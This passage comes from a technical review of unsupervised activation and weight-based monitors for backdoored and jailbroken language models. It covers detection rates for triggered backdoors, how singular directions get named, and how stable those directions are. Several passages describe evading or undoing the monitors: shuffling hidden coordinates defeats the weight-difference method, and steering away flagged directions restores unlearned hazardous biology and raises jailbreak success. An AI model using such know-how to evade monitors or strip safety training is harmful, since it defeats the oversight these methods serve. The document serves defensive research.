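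| Fine-tuning | What the monitor should detect | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One trigger word | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | Several triggers together | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | Any one of several triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| LoRA | A statement that the year is 2024 | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | The phrase "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.2% |
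| All weights | One trigger word | 82% | 99% | 1.0% |
| All weights | Two triggers together | 38% | 56% | 1.0% |
| All weights | Either of two triggers | 47% | 73% | 1.0% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One trigger string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning | Questions about Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning | Questions about hazardous biology and hacking | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning | Harmful requests | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

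The monitor does best on LoRA models, perhaps because the top 20 directions can capture most or all of such a small change. When fine-tuning alters all the weights, the change can spread over many more directions. The averages for fully fine-tuned models also slightly understate the method's performance, because they include versions saved after 100 and 200 training steps, before the backdoors took hold at around step 250. Counting only the later versions raises the detection rate from 56% to 72% for backdoors that require two triggers together, and from 73% to 80% for those that either of two triggers can activate.

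Several detection rates are much lower before the model answers than afterwards. A monitor that raises an alarm only while the model is writing has to interrupt it, and the user may already have seen part of a harmful answer.

On the five models with poisoned human feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor with two alternatives, allowing false positive rates of up to 2%. Their monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts on every model. BEAT, which tests whether adding a text to a harmful request stops the model from refusing, caught between 0% and 17%. A simpler baseline, which measures how much the two models' hidden states differ in size, caught between 12% and 97%.

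Steering experiments suggest that the directions affect behaviour. When the researchers removed the components along flagged directions while the models answered, the model that had unlearned hazardous biology regained 77% of its original performance on a biology test. For the model trained to resist harmful requests, steering combined with a short prompt prefix raised the attack success rate from 10% to 82%. The same calculation can therefore help an attacker undo safety training if the weights of both models are public.

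### What the methods need instead of labels

Each method needs something in place of labels. HaloScope needs a mixed sample in which false answers are common enough to influence the top directions but still in the minority. Spectral signatures require the training data, with the poisoned examples still in it. The weight method requires the operator to have the base model and a large stock of normal traffic, but not a mixed sample or the training data.

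A company that fine-tunes its own model has the base model, but someone who downloads a model may not. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights alone, and detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. Even when the base model is available, an attacker can defeat the method by shuffling the order of the fine-tuned model's hidden coordinates, which makes subtracting the base weights meaningless. The operator could notice this because the difference between the two sets of weights would become very large. A danger that was already in the base model doesn't appear in the difference.

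The normal traffic must also be free of the danger, since a single triggered conversation can widen a range enough to hide later ones. The researchers attribute the 27% in the table to this, because that model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. Common triggers are only part of the explanation, though. With rarer trigger words, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts before the answer, but the rate at the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%.

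The case for finding directions without labels is strongest for backdoors, where labelled harmful requests may be of little use. In the model from the PCA experiment, probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences separated harmful prompts from benign ones but couldn't fully separate triggered prompts from untriggered ones. A direction from the weight difference separated triggered from untriggered prompts cleanly. That direction ranked twelfth in its matrix, so a monitor that used just the top direction would have missed it. However, similar generic pairs worked very well for Anthropic's sleeper agents.

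One objection to these directions is that a large change in the weights need not be dangerous. When Zhong and Raghunathan looked at the conversations with the most extreme values in three popular open models, they found jailbreak attempts, but also marketing plans and requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. An alarm therefore shows only that an input is unusual along a direction that fine-tuning changed, and someone has to find out why. A false positive rate of 1% is also 20 times the rate at which Anthropic's two-stage system flagged real traffic.

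Developers would also find it hard to know how often such a monitor misses a danger that nobody has labelled. All the detection rates above come from behaviours the researchers already knew about. A developer could estimate the miss rate by planting test backdoors in copies of the model, but the estimate might not hold for a real backdoor. Among the two-trigger models whose weights had all changed, detection after step 250 ranged from 17% to 100%, although the models differed only in their trigger words and length of training.

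## Do singular directions stand for things a person can name?

Some singular directions match things a person can name, at least roughly. The best examples come from decomposing the change that safety training makes to a model, and the case is much weaker for directions taken from ordinary hidden states. An operator can use a name such as "role-play" to know what to look for after an alarm, but a wrong name may be worse than none because it could lead the operator to dismiss a real attack.

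### Four ways to name a direction

JBShield's vocabulary read-out, also called the logit lens, is the method that takes the least compute. It scores each token on a direction v as w · v, where w is the token's row in the model's output matrix. But the output matrix is meant for hidden states from the final layer. Pan and colleagues argue that the read-out doesn't suit directions from a fine-tuning shift, which need not resemble any token's vector. The score also grows with the length of w, so a few tokens with long vectors can rank highest for many unrelated directions. This may be why JBShield got nearly the same fragments for two very different attacks.

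Another method is to list the inputs that score highest on the direction, though the result depends on which inputs the developer searches. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, used such lists to name features in a small Llama model. One feature's strongest tokens were all the word "here", which came from a stock opening, "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario", that the researchers had put in every prompt. A less obvious problem is that all the prompts came from collections of harmful requests, so even a feature that responded to long sentences would have had only harmful prompts on its list. The developer can reduce the risk of misnaming a feature by including ordinary prompts and looking at middling and low scores as well as high ones.

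Token attribution starts from a prompt's score and works backwards through the network to find which tokens produced it. Pan and colleagues project the hidden state onto a direction v, square the result, and pass it back layer by layer while keeping the total constant. This shows which words mattered, which a list of whole prompts does not. But squaring discards the sign, so tokens that push a prompt far along v look the same as tokens that push it far the other way. The method also distributes the whole total however small it is, so some tokens always rank highest, even for a meaningless direction.

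The fourth method is to remove the direction, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction, and see how the model's behaviour changes. Unlike the other three, it tests whether the model uses the direction. Either result, a change in behaviour or no change, can still mislead. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an experiment that used an SVD to find directions for the language of a text and then projected them out. Probes retrained afterwards still scored near 1, so the hidden states still contained information about the language.

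Removal can also make an unimportant direction look important, as Delisle and Tan found with sparse autoencoders. These networks sometimes rebuild the very large first principal component from several features that point partly away from it. The features' perpendicular parts cancel out until one feature is removed. In four models, removing only the perpendicular part, which leaves the first component intact, caused 88% to 100% of the damage. Singular directions avoid this problem because they are perpendicular to each other, so removing one doesn't change the scores on the others at that layer.

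A direction's name is a prediction about prompts nobody has looked at, whichever method produced it. A developer who calls a direction "role-play" can test the name by writing new prompts on the same topics with and without role-play, then checking whether the direction separates them.

### Naming the directions of a safety fine-tuning shift

Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,300 harmful prompts, including several kinds of jailbreak, and 1,300 harmless ones. The average harmfulness of its answers to jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

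They took hidden states from each layer at the first generated token, before and after training. If x is a hidden state before training and x′ is the one after, they chose a matrix W and a vector b to minimise the average of

‖x′ − (Wx + b)‖².

The fitted shift is then (W − I)x + b. Writing the SVD of W − I as a sum gives

(W − I)x = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ.

As in Zhong and Raghunathan's decomposition, the vectors vᵢ determine which inputs the training affected, and the uᵢ determine where it moved them. Pan and colleagues interpret the vᵢ. They write L14-C6 for the sixth direction at layer 14 and call each layer's first direction dominant.

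The weaker directions may be less certain than this suggests. The hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, but there were only 2,600 training prompts. If each prompt supplied one hidden state per layer, infinitely many matrices W would fit the data perfectly, and the resulting W would depend on the fitting software.

With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank of the shift peaked around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the final layer. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, it was still rising at the final layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that preference training leads to more varied outputs. They write in the main text that the supervised model learned to refuse, but in the appendix they describe its target outputs as labels, safe or unsafe. Choosing between two labels may well need only one direction at the final layer, so the low rank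 there may not carry over to models trained to write refusals.

In the later layers, the dominant direction predicted refusals about as well as the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had defined. The refusal direction did better in the early layers.

Pan and colleagues also looked for the most accurate of the first 100 shift directions at each layer. Its accuracy came closer to that of the refusal direction, yet all the directions had cosines near zero with the refusal direction. They conclude that the refusal direction combines many safety directions. This is possible, because a vector made from equal parts of 100 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.1 with each, but unrelated directions also have cosines near zero. Adding up the 100 squared cosines would help distinguish these two cases. The sum would be near 1 if the refusal direction were such a combination, and about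 0.02 if it were no closer to these directions than a random vector is.

To name individual directions, the researchers applied token attribution to a jailbreak prompt they had written themselves. It tells ChatGPT that it doesn't obey the safety policy, sets up a fictional study of online communities that promote divisive ideologies, and asks for an answer that starts with cheerful agreement. The last column shows how much each direction contributes to the dominant direction at layer 25:

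| Direction | Most relevant tokens | Tokens from the vocabulary read-out | Relevance to L25-C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L14-C1 | divisive, ideologies, PT, not | study, happy, PT, analysis | 0.517 |
| L14-C2 | Imagine, fictional, hypothetical | safety, help, happy, divisive | −0.108 |
| L14-C5 | Chat, G, PT | PT, full stop, apostrophe, space | 0.094 |
| L14-C6 | happy, help, Imagine | obey, Start, how, Chat | 0.086 |
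| L15-C1 | PT, divisive, ideologies, safety | study, experi, hypothetical, happy | 0.582 |

Pan and colleagues read L14-C1 as the harmful subject, L14-C2 as hypothetical framing, and L14-C5 as mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks. L14-C6 responds to a promise of help combined with an imaginary scenario, a pattern typical of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model refines the prompt. The negative value for L14-C2 suggests that hypothetical framing makes a refusal less likely.

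The attributed tokens are much easier to interpret than the read-outs, but the comparison may be unfair to the read-outs. Every token in the read-out column also occurs in the prompt, which would be very unlikely if the read-out had ranked the whole vocabulary, so it probably ranked only the prompt's tokens. The evidence for the directions' names is also imperfect. "PT", a fragment of "ChatGPT", is also among the top tokens for the supposed harmful-subject direction, and the table omits the third and fourth directions at layer 14. One prompt also can't show that L14-C2 would respond to fictional framing in general.

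The removal experiment is better evidence. When the researchers removed L14-C6 while the model was answering, the model could no longer refuse PAIR prompts but still handled the other attacks. Removing L25-C1 eliminated all refusals. The first result fits the name suggested by the tokens, and a vague "harm" direction wouldn't obviously produce it.

Alternatively, removing L14-C6 might weaken every newly learned refusal a little, with refusals of PAIR failing first because PAIR was harder for the model to learn to refuse than most of the attacks. After training with ten examples of each attack, PAIR's harmfulness score was still 0.14, compared with less than 0.07 for six others. Removing L14-C6 also raised perplexity on ordinary instructions from 6.59 to 7.32, so its effects weren't confined to PAIR. Removing the dominant direction raised perplexity less, to 7.04. Removing L14-C5 or a random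 direction instead would show whether the effect on PAIR is specific to L14-C6.

A direction's name at one layer may still apply at the next, because in most layers a direction gets most of its relevance from its counterpart in the layer before, as L20-C1 does from L19-C1. In the early layers, directions get their relevance from several earlier directions, so each of these layers would need its own names.

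A shift can contain directions that don't help the model meet its training objective, although Pan and colleagues offer a proof that it can't. They argue that a useless direction could be removed without changing performance, and that this contradicts the assumption that training had nearly reached the best possible performance. There is no contradiction, because unchanged performance is still nearly the best possible. Pan and colleagues also say that a direction can help with training without meaning anything to a person.

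### Reading directions from the weights

In 2022, researchers decomposed the weights of GPT-2 models and used the vocabulary read-out to name singular directions of the attention and feed-forward matrices. Many of the stronger directions gave coherent lists of tokens. In one attention head, a direction had tokens about fire at one end and tokens about ice at the other. The first direction of a matrix usually gave only very common or very rare tokens. Deleting the fire direction made the word "fire" less likely, but deleting one direction from one head rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

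*Beyond Components* (2025) decomposes the weights of each attention and feed-forward component of GPT-2 Small, then learns a multiplier for every singular value to find which directions the model needs for a task. Only some of the directions in each attention head matter for the task. The method can split a head with a known function into smaller sub-functions. It relies on the task for guidance, so it isn't a fully unsupervised way to discover meanings.

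Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed the output matrix, which has one row per token. Each singular direction gives every token a score, so the top tokens are available immediately. Miyashita examined the first 30 directions in each of three models, and the themes differed a lot:

- In GPT-OSS-120B, they included punctuation, programming terms, and capitalised words such as VALID and REQUIRED.
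- In Gemma-2-2B, the first direction listed words with the long s of early printing, such as "myſelf". Others listed French adjectives and adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably".
- In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions listed Korean characters that shared a script but not a meaning.

Miyashita measured each list's coherence as the average cosine similarity between its tokens' rows in the matrix. This score doesn't correspond well to how easy a list is to name. The Korean lists scored around 0.65, but a readable list of English nouns in GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.10.

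Several of the Qwen directions contained words Miyashita considered too inappropriate to publish. These words appeared in both the base and instruction-tuned models. Miyashita recommends the method as a routine check before a model's release, to supplement existing safety tests. But the words were in lists with low coherence, mixed with unrelated vocabulary, so those directions don't seem to represent a single harmful concept. A model also needs to represent offensive words to recognise them. Miyashita acknowledges that the coherence score can't distinguish shared meaning from shared script, that three models are too few to generalise from, and that the connection between these directions and the model's behaviour is still unknown.

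The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. Miyashita's code lists only the highest-scoring tokens, so the sign the software returns determines which end of each direction the reader sees. Miyashita found no comparable vocabulary in Gemma or GPT-OSS-120B, but that result covers only one end of each direction. Listing the lowest-scoring tokens as well would take one more line of code.

### Why a singular direction may not match a concept

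Singular directions must be perpendicular, even when the directions for a model's concepts are not. Suppose two concepts have directions 60° apart, and they appear equally often but never together. The top singular direction lies midway between them, so both concepts score 0.87 on it and it can't be used to tell them apart. On the second direction, one scores 0.5 and the other −0.5, so it represents the contrast between the concepts rather than either one.

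Some evidence suggests that real features overlap like this. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that learned features don't tend to become perpendicular unless training penalises overlap. Adding the penalty didn't noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on maths problems, so the overlap may not be necessary. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that overlap may carry information, with the angle between two features reflecting how their meanings are related. If so, an SVD would lose part of that structure by forcing its axes to be perpendicular.

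A model may also store more features than it has dimensions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and a model can use them all if only a few are active at once. An SVD of hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B returns at most 4,096 directions, so if the model uses 50,000 features, most of them can't have a singular direction of their own.

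A two-dimensional example shows how this makes the directions arbitrary. Suppose three features point at 0°, 120° and 240° and are active equally often, one at a time. The two singular values are then equal, so any perpendicular pair of axes is a valid set of singular directions. If the first axis matches the first feature, the other two features have components of 0.87 and −0.87 along the second axis. Any name for that axis would have to cover both of those features, one at each end.

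Nearly equal singular values cause a similar problem in real matrices. In Miyashita's results for GPT-OSS-120B, the 11th to 20th singular values fall from 5.80 to 5.07, and neighbouring values differ by less than 3%. The names given to the individual directions may be unstable, even if the space those directions span together is stable.

In Gemma's output matrix, one theme is spread over several singular directions. The top tokens of the first, fifth and sixth directions all include "myſelf", "itſelf" and "Monſieur". These directions can share top tokens because they only have to be perpendicular over the scores of all 256,000 tokens. A single direction can also combine different properties. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a physics model whose tenth principal component combined clean and auxiliary activity, which a sparse autoencoder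 assigned to separate features.

### Do sparse autoencoders give better names?

Researchers designed sparse autoencoders partly to deal with superposition. A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b,

where the dⱼ are learned directions and b is a constant. There can be many more directions than coordinates, and they need not be perpendicular, but only a few of the zⱼ may be non-zero for any one input. As *Position* (2025) points out, PCA is the best solution for an autoencoder whose two halves are both linear. Sparsity is what makes the extra directions useful, because without it there would be endless ways to combine them.

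*Position* recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, which a monitor without labels must also do. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) likewise says that PCA finds some important directions, but few with a single meaning apart from hand-picked cases, and that sparse autoencoders do better. Delisle and Tan found that their autoencoders, using 64 features per input, reconstructed hidden states better than PCA with 64 components, even when PCA could choose a different 64 for each input. But the autoencoders left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

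Autoencoder features often have several meanings too. Aswal and Hudelot trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on a layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Only 473 were active enough to study, and 339 of those responded mainly to boilerplate or function words. The other 134 each responded strongly to several categories of harm, so none could be used to detect just one category.

The researchers still built a monitor from those 134 features. Their best rule flagged a prompt if at least eight features fired on the same token. It caught 79% of harmful prompts but also flagged 22% of harmless ones, far too many for ordinary traffic. A small version of Llama Guard caught 39% with no false alarms.

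Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a space with 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all common ones, which is discouraging for anyone looking for a rare danger. An SVD could match at most about 3% of the features, because it would give only 100 directions.

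They then tested autoencoders on hidden states from real models. For comparison, they trained versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, as scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

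The partly random versions could still learn a good deal. In one, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to change. Even so, the small gap in interpretability shows that a plausible name is weak evidence that a direction matters to the model. The same is true of singular directions, so a developer could also run the naming procedure on random directions and trust the names only if the singular directions do clearly better.

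For a given matrix, the SVD is more repeatable than an autoencoder, whose result depends on its random starting point. When Delisle and Tan retrained theirs, between 44% and 68% of all the features reappeared, even after they had dealt with the first principal component. They also found that penalising large activations raised the reappearance rate of the most important features in GPT-2 from 6% to 95%. Repeatable directions are convenient for a monitor, but they can still be mixtures of several concepts.

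*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a compromise between the two methods. It divides activation space into regions and gives each region its own small set of directions, so a direction needs to make sense only for inputs in that region. The method did better than existing unsupervised methods on recent benchmarks, and often better than supervised ones.

### A small shift may need only a few directions

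The argument from superposition applies most strongly to a model's hidden states as a whole, which have to represent everything the model knows. Safety fine-tuning may change the response to only a few features, and the decomposition of W − I doesn't need to represent the rest. This would explain why Pan and colleagues could name directions in the shift even though directions from the hidden states failed to predict refusals.

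The case for a nameable direction is strongest when the shift has a rank of exactly 1. There is then only one singular direction, so it doesn't have to be perpendicular to any others and can't mix with one that has a similar singular value. An effective rank of 1 is a weaker condition, because other directions may have nonzero singular values below the chosen threshold.

A single direction can combine several concepts. Suppose a and b are the directions for two kinds of harm, and fine-tuning makes the model respond to both by moving along u. The change is uaᵀ + ubᵀ = u(a + b)ᵀ, which has rank 1, and its singular direction points along a + b. "Harmful subject" could be a fair name for this direction. A monitor could use it to detect either kind of harm, but the operator couldn't tell from the result which kind had occurred.

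If the model instead learns a separate response to each harm, the shift has rank 2. The SVD finds the correct plane, but because its axes must be perpendicular, each may mix the two responses, as in the 60° example. A developer with a few labelled prompts of each kind can look for better axes within the plane, which makes this problem easier to fix than superposition across thousands of dimensions.

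Choosing how many directions to keep is also harder when small ones can matter. A monitor that used only the dominant direction at layer 14 would have discarded L14-C6, which is apparently responsible for refusing PAIR. Pan and colleagues expect the effective rank to rise as models get larger and training data more varied, which would leave more directions to name and make each one harder to interpret. They suggest decomposing the shift over shorter stretches of training, or separately for each type of data, to keep the number manageable.

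## Do the directions stay the same from one input to another?

An operator who has found that a direction represents role-play needs that label to stay accurate on new prompts. It can fail in three ways. A new calibration sample may give different directions. Other kinds of text may have different directions from the calibration texts. Or a new kind of input may score differently on a fixed direction even though it is no more or less harmful than earlier inputs. Statistical theory covers the effect of a new sample quite well. There is little evidence about different kinds of text, and the best evidence about fixed directions comes from differences of means and sparse autoencoders, not from singular directions.

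### A new sample can rotate the directions

The singular directions of a centred activation matrix are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix. The eigenvalues λ are the variances along them. A calibration set gives only an estimate Σ̂ of the true covariance matrix Σ, and the Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the error can rotate each direction. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a convenient version. If θ is the angle between the true j-th direction and the estimated one, then

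sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

The norm in the numerator is the largest error in the variance along any direction. The denominator is the gap between λⱼ and the closest other eigenvalue, so the same error can rotate a direction much further if another direction has almost the same variance.

Suppose two directions have variances of 10 and 9 and are uncorrelated, but their covariance in a sample is 1. The estimated covariance matrix then has 10 and 9 on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. Its top eigenvector is rotated from the true one by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2 × 1/(10 − 9) = 2, so θ is about 32°. If the variances are 10 and 2 instead, tan 2θ is 2/8 and θ is about 7°.

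| Variances | Gap | Error | Actual rotation | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 1 | 1 | 32° | None, since 2 × 1/1 is more than 1 |
| 10 and 2 | 8 | 1 | 7° | 14° |

An error of 1 is common. For normally distributed data, the sample covariance between two uncorrelated directions has a standard deviation of about √(λ₁λ₂/N). With variances of 10 and 9 and a calibration set of 90 inputs, that equals 1. To cut the rotation from 32° to 7°, the error must fall to 0.125, which takes about 5,800 inputs.

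The estimated variances fluctuate too. With 90 inputs, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than the gap between them, so the two directions can easily swap ranks. A monitor that reads "direction 1" would then be reading the former direction 2. JBShield takes its top directions from about 30 pairs, and this instability may be one reason its accuracy on some attacks depended so much on the number of calibration prompts.

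The plane that two directions span can be stable even when the directions aren't. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives a bound on how far the plane tilts, which uses only the gap in variance after the last direction kept. If the second direction has a variance of 9 and the third has a variance of 2, that gap is 7. With an error of 1, the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated planes is at most 2/7, so the plane tilts by no more than 17°.

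Whether a rotation within the plane matters depends on how the scores are used. Suppose an input scores 3 on the first direction and 4 on the second. After a rotation of 32°, its scores can become about 4.7 and 1.8. The squared scores add up to 25 both times, so a monitor that thresholds the total energy in the plane gives the same result. But an operator who explains the alarm by naming the strongest direction would name the second direction before the rotation and the first after it.

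### Testing stability by resampling

Developers can't calculate the bound exactly because they don't know the true covariance matrix. They can estimate the instability by bootstrap resampling instead:

1. Draw N inputs at random from the N in the calibration set, with replacement. Some inputs appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Recompute the singular directions from this new set.
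3. Compare them with the original directions.
4. Repeat this 100 times or more, and look at how much the comparison varies.

The absolute value of the cosine measures how closely two single directions match, since their signs are arbitrary. Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces match. If the columns of V and W are the two sets of kept directions, the singular values of VᵀW are the cosines of the principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already used. If every principal angle is zero, the subspaces are identical, even if the kept directions differ.

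If two directions rotate by 32° within the plane they span, each has a cosine of 0.85 with its old version, but the plane stays the same, so both principal angles between the old and new planes are zero. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) reports both kinds of comparison so that readers can distinguish a stable subspace from a stable set of axes.

Papers summarise principal angles in different ways, which makes their numbers hard to compare. For example, an angle of 32° has a cosine of 0.85 and a squared cosine of 0.72, but *Neural FOXP2* (2026) uses one minus the sine, which gives 0.47.

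With a lot of data, the main subspace can be very stable. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *DOG-DPO*, their work on selecting safety training data, using the differences between a small Gemma model's hidden states for preferred and rejected answers. They split each dataset into random halves and compared the top 50 principal components of the two halves. The mean cosine of the principal angles was 0.918 for a dataset of 5,721 pairs and 0.965 for one of 130,575. A few directions could still be unstable, because the mean could be 0.965 with 48 of the 50 angles at zero and the other two above 80°. JBShield used 30 pairs, about a hundredth of the number in each half of the smaller dataset.

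Results from smaller samples are less reassuring. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, had ChatGPT and Gemini generate requests in five categories, such as copyright and deception. They kept 100 requests per category and used 60 for training. They gave a model each request twice, instructing it once to comply and once to refuse. They then subtracted one hidden state from the other, centred the differences and computed an SVD. After removing the two directions most correlated with the model's decision to refuse, they kept the top two directions for each category.

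When Sharma and colleagues resampled the training data, the mean subspace overlap, measured as the average squared cosine, was 0.69 for Llama-3-8B, 0.40 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 for Mistral-7B. They call the subspaces "highly reproducible" because two random planes would have an overlap of about 0.0005. But that baseline is very easy to exceed in thousands of dimensions, and two planes have an overlap of 0.33 when both angles between them are 55°.

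The figures are also close to the overlaps between different categories in the same paper, which average 0.67, 0.27 and 0.33 over the last 12 layers. If a category's plane matches its own resampled version about as well as it matches other categories' planes, it isn't a stable description of that category. The instability may be partly due to the method, because centring and removing the decision directions take away the strongest signal the pairs share, and the remaining directions may have similar variances.

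Trained probes also vary with the sample. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares probe directions for moral concepts across 200 bootstrap resamples with the original directions. The average cosine was 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers and above 0.80 in the other ten. The paper counts a cosine above 0.8 as stable, which allows a rotation of up to 37°. The direction for care and harm, the concept closest to safety, was the least stable and passed the threshold in only 10 of the 16 layers.

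A direction can pass every resampling test and still represent the wrong property. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) makes this point about a chemistry model whose directions had a median bootstrap cosine close to 1 for nearly all the properties studied. If all the harmful prompts in a calibration set are long, they will be long in every resample, and the SVD may return a very stable direction for length rather than harmfulness.

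### Do different texts use different directions?

The most direct experiment on this question is a small, informal one posted on the forum LessWrong. In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) looked for the directions that Llama-3-8B needs for a particular text, and described the outcome of a few days of work as "kind of a null result".

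tailcalled stacked the vectors for every token and every layer into one matrix and computed its SVD. The next step was to run the model again, but let each layer add only vectors lying within the top n singular directions. The smallest n at which the text was as probable as under the unmodified model counted as the number of dimensions the text needed. A short passage on the meaning of life needed 1,886 of the 4,096. These directions did carry something about the topic, because the restricted model wrote broken sentences about being happy even without a prompt.

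tailcalled compared four texts: the passage, an explanation of relativity, a message of congratulations and a list of English–French translations. Two random subspaces with 1,886 dimensions each would share about 1,886²/4,096, or 868, dimensions. Surprisingly, the overlaps between the four texts matched this kind of prediction to within about 1%, as if each text's directions had been chosen at random.

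tailcalled then repeated the analysis on 1,291 texts that the model had generated without a prompt. Every dimension was used by about half of the texts or more, so there was no sign of dimensions reserved for one subject. To be precise, the calculation adds up how much of a dimension lies inside each text's subspace. A total of half could mean that half the texts use the dimension fully or that all of them use half of it.

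These results don't show that a monitor's directions would differ between texts. The experiment counts the strongest direction and the 1,886th equally, but a monitor might use only the top ten. If two texts had the same top 25 directions and their other directions were random, their expected overlap would rise from 868 to about 876, a change of less than 1%, which is too small for the experiment to detect.

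The number 1,886 may also depend on the length of the text. The passage has roughly 70 tokens and the model has 32 layers, so the matrix has about 2,240 rows. It can't have more non-zero singular values than rows, even if the model would use more dimensions for a longer text on the same subject.

tailcalled points out other weaknesses. Pooling all the layers assumes that a direction means the same thing throughout the model. Ranking directions by singular value may not put the most important ones first. Most of the 1,291 texts were also maths problems, so they were a poor sample of different subjects.

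Later work suggests that pooling is a problem, at least in the early layers. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a separate SVD for each layer. The resulting subspaces overlapped little between early layers but a lot between middle and late ones. The researchers also found a subspace shared across contexts in the middle-to-late layers, and the match improved as they increased the number of examples in the prompt from 1 to 24. Their method searches for what several datasets have in common, so a high match is partly a product of the method.

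*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) pools all tokens and layers, as tailcalled did, but measures variance instead of the probability of a text. On six simple tasks, such as naming antonyms and capital cities, the top 30 principal components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance in models with about 5,000 dimensions. Both results can be true because a few directions may account for most of the variance while the model needs thousands of weak ones to reproduce a text, as Salfati's experiments on GPT-2 also suggest.

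Another test, reported in *Beyond Language* (2026), swaps Mistral-7B's hidden states between English and mathematical-notation versions of the same problem. Swapping only the part inside a shared "reasoning subspace" gave an average token overlap of 0.96, compared with 0.56 for swapping the whole hidden state. The gap was similar across five kinds of reasoning, including arithmetic and logic. However, swapping any small part of the hidden state should disturb the output less than swapping all of it, so the fair comparison is with a random subspace of the same size.

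In the *DOG-DPO* experiments, changing which dataset supplied the main directions made almost no difference to the trained model's safety. This is weak evidence that the datasets share directions, because the method also keeps extra directions specific to each dataset.

### When a fixed direction meets a new kind of input

A deployed monitor keeps its directions fixed, so what matters is whether harmful inputs of a new kind still score higher than harmless ones.

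Jailbreaks can change the scores in quite different ways. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction at a template token after it. Both were differences of means from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, successful jailbreaks gave these readings:

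| Attack | Method | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both readings during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Rewords the request | Negative | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in computer code | Low | Low | Moderate |

A monitor that measures only harmfulness in the prompt would miss PAIR, and one that measures only refusal would miss DAN. Both would probably miss CodeAttack, whose prompts lie close to harmless ones.

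The PAIR result seems to conflict with JBShield, whose toxic direction must have been active on almost all PAIR jailbreaks in Mistral-7B. One possible explanation is that this "toxic" direction partly represents refusal, since JBShield uses activations from the last token of the whole prompt, close to where Chua and colleagues measured refusal.

Monitoring the response as well as the prompt would help with all three attacks, though perhaps less than the table suggests. Chua and colleagues measure each type of attack at the response token where its signal is strongest, but a live monitor couldn't choose the token that way because the type of attack would be unknown.

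At layer 27, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the answer stay aligned, as do the two refusal directions. The harmfulness directions are nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions. At layer 12, all four directions lie close to a single axis, so a monitor there couldn't distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

A change of language can cause problems for a safety monitor even without an attack. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) studied three models in eight languages, using sparse autoencoder features that predict whether the model's answer will be harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, these features pointed in similar directions to features for the language of the prompt, especially in the late layers, where the safety signal is strongest. In Gemma 2 9B, the two kinds of feature were largely separate. English had the least in common with the other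 languages, so a monitor calibrated in English may work less well in them.

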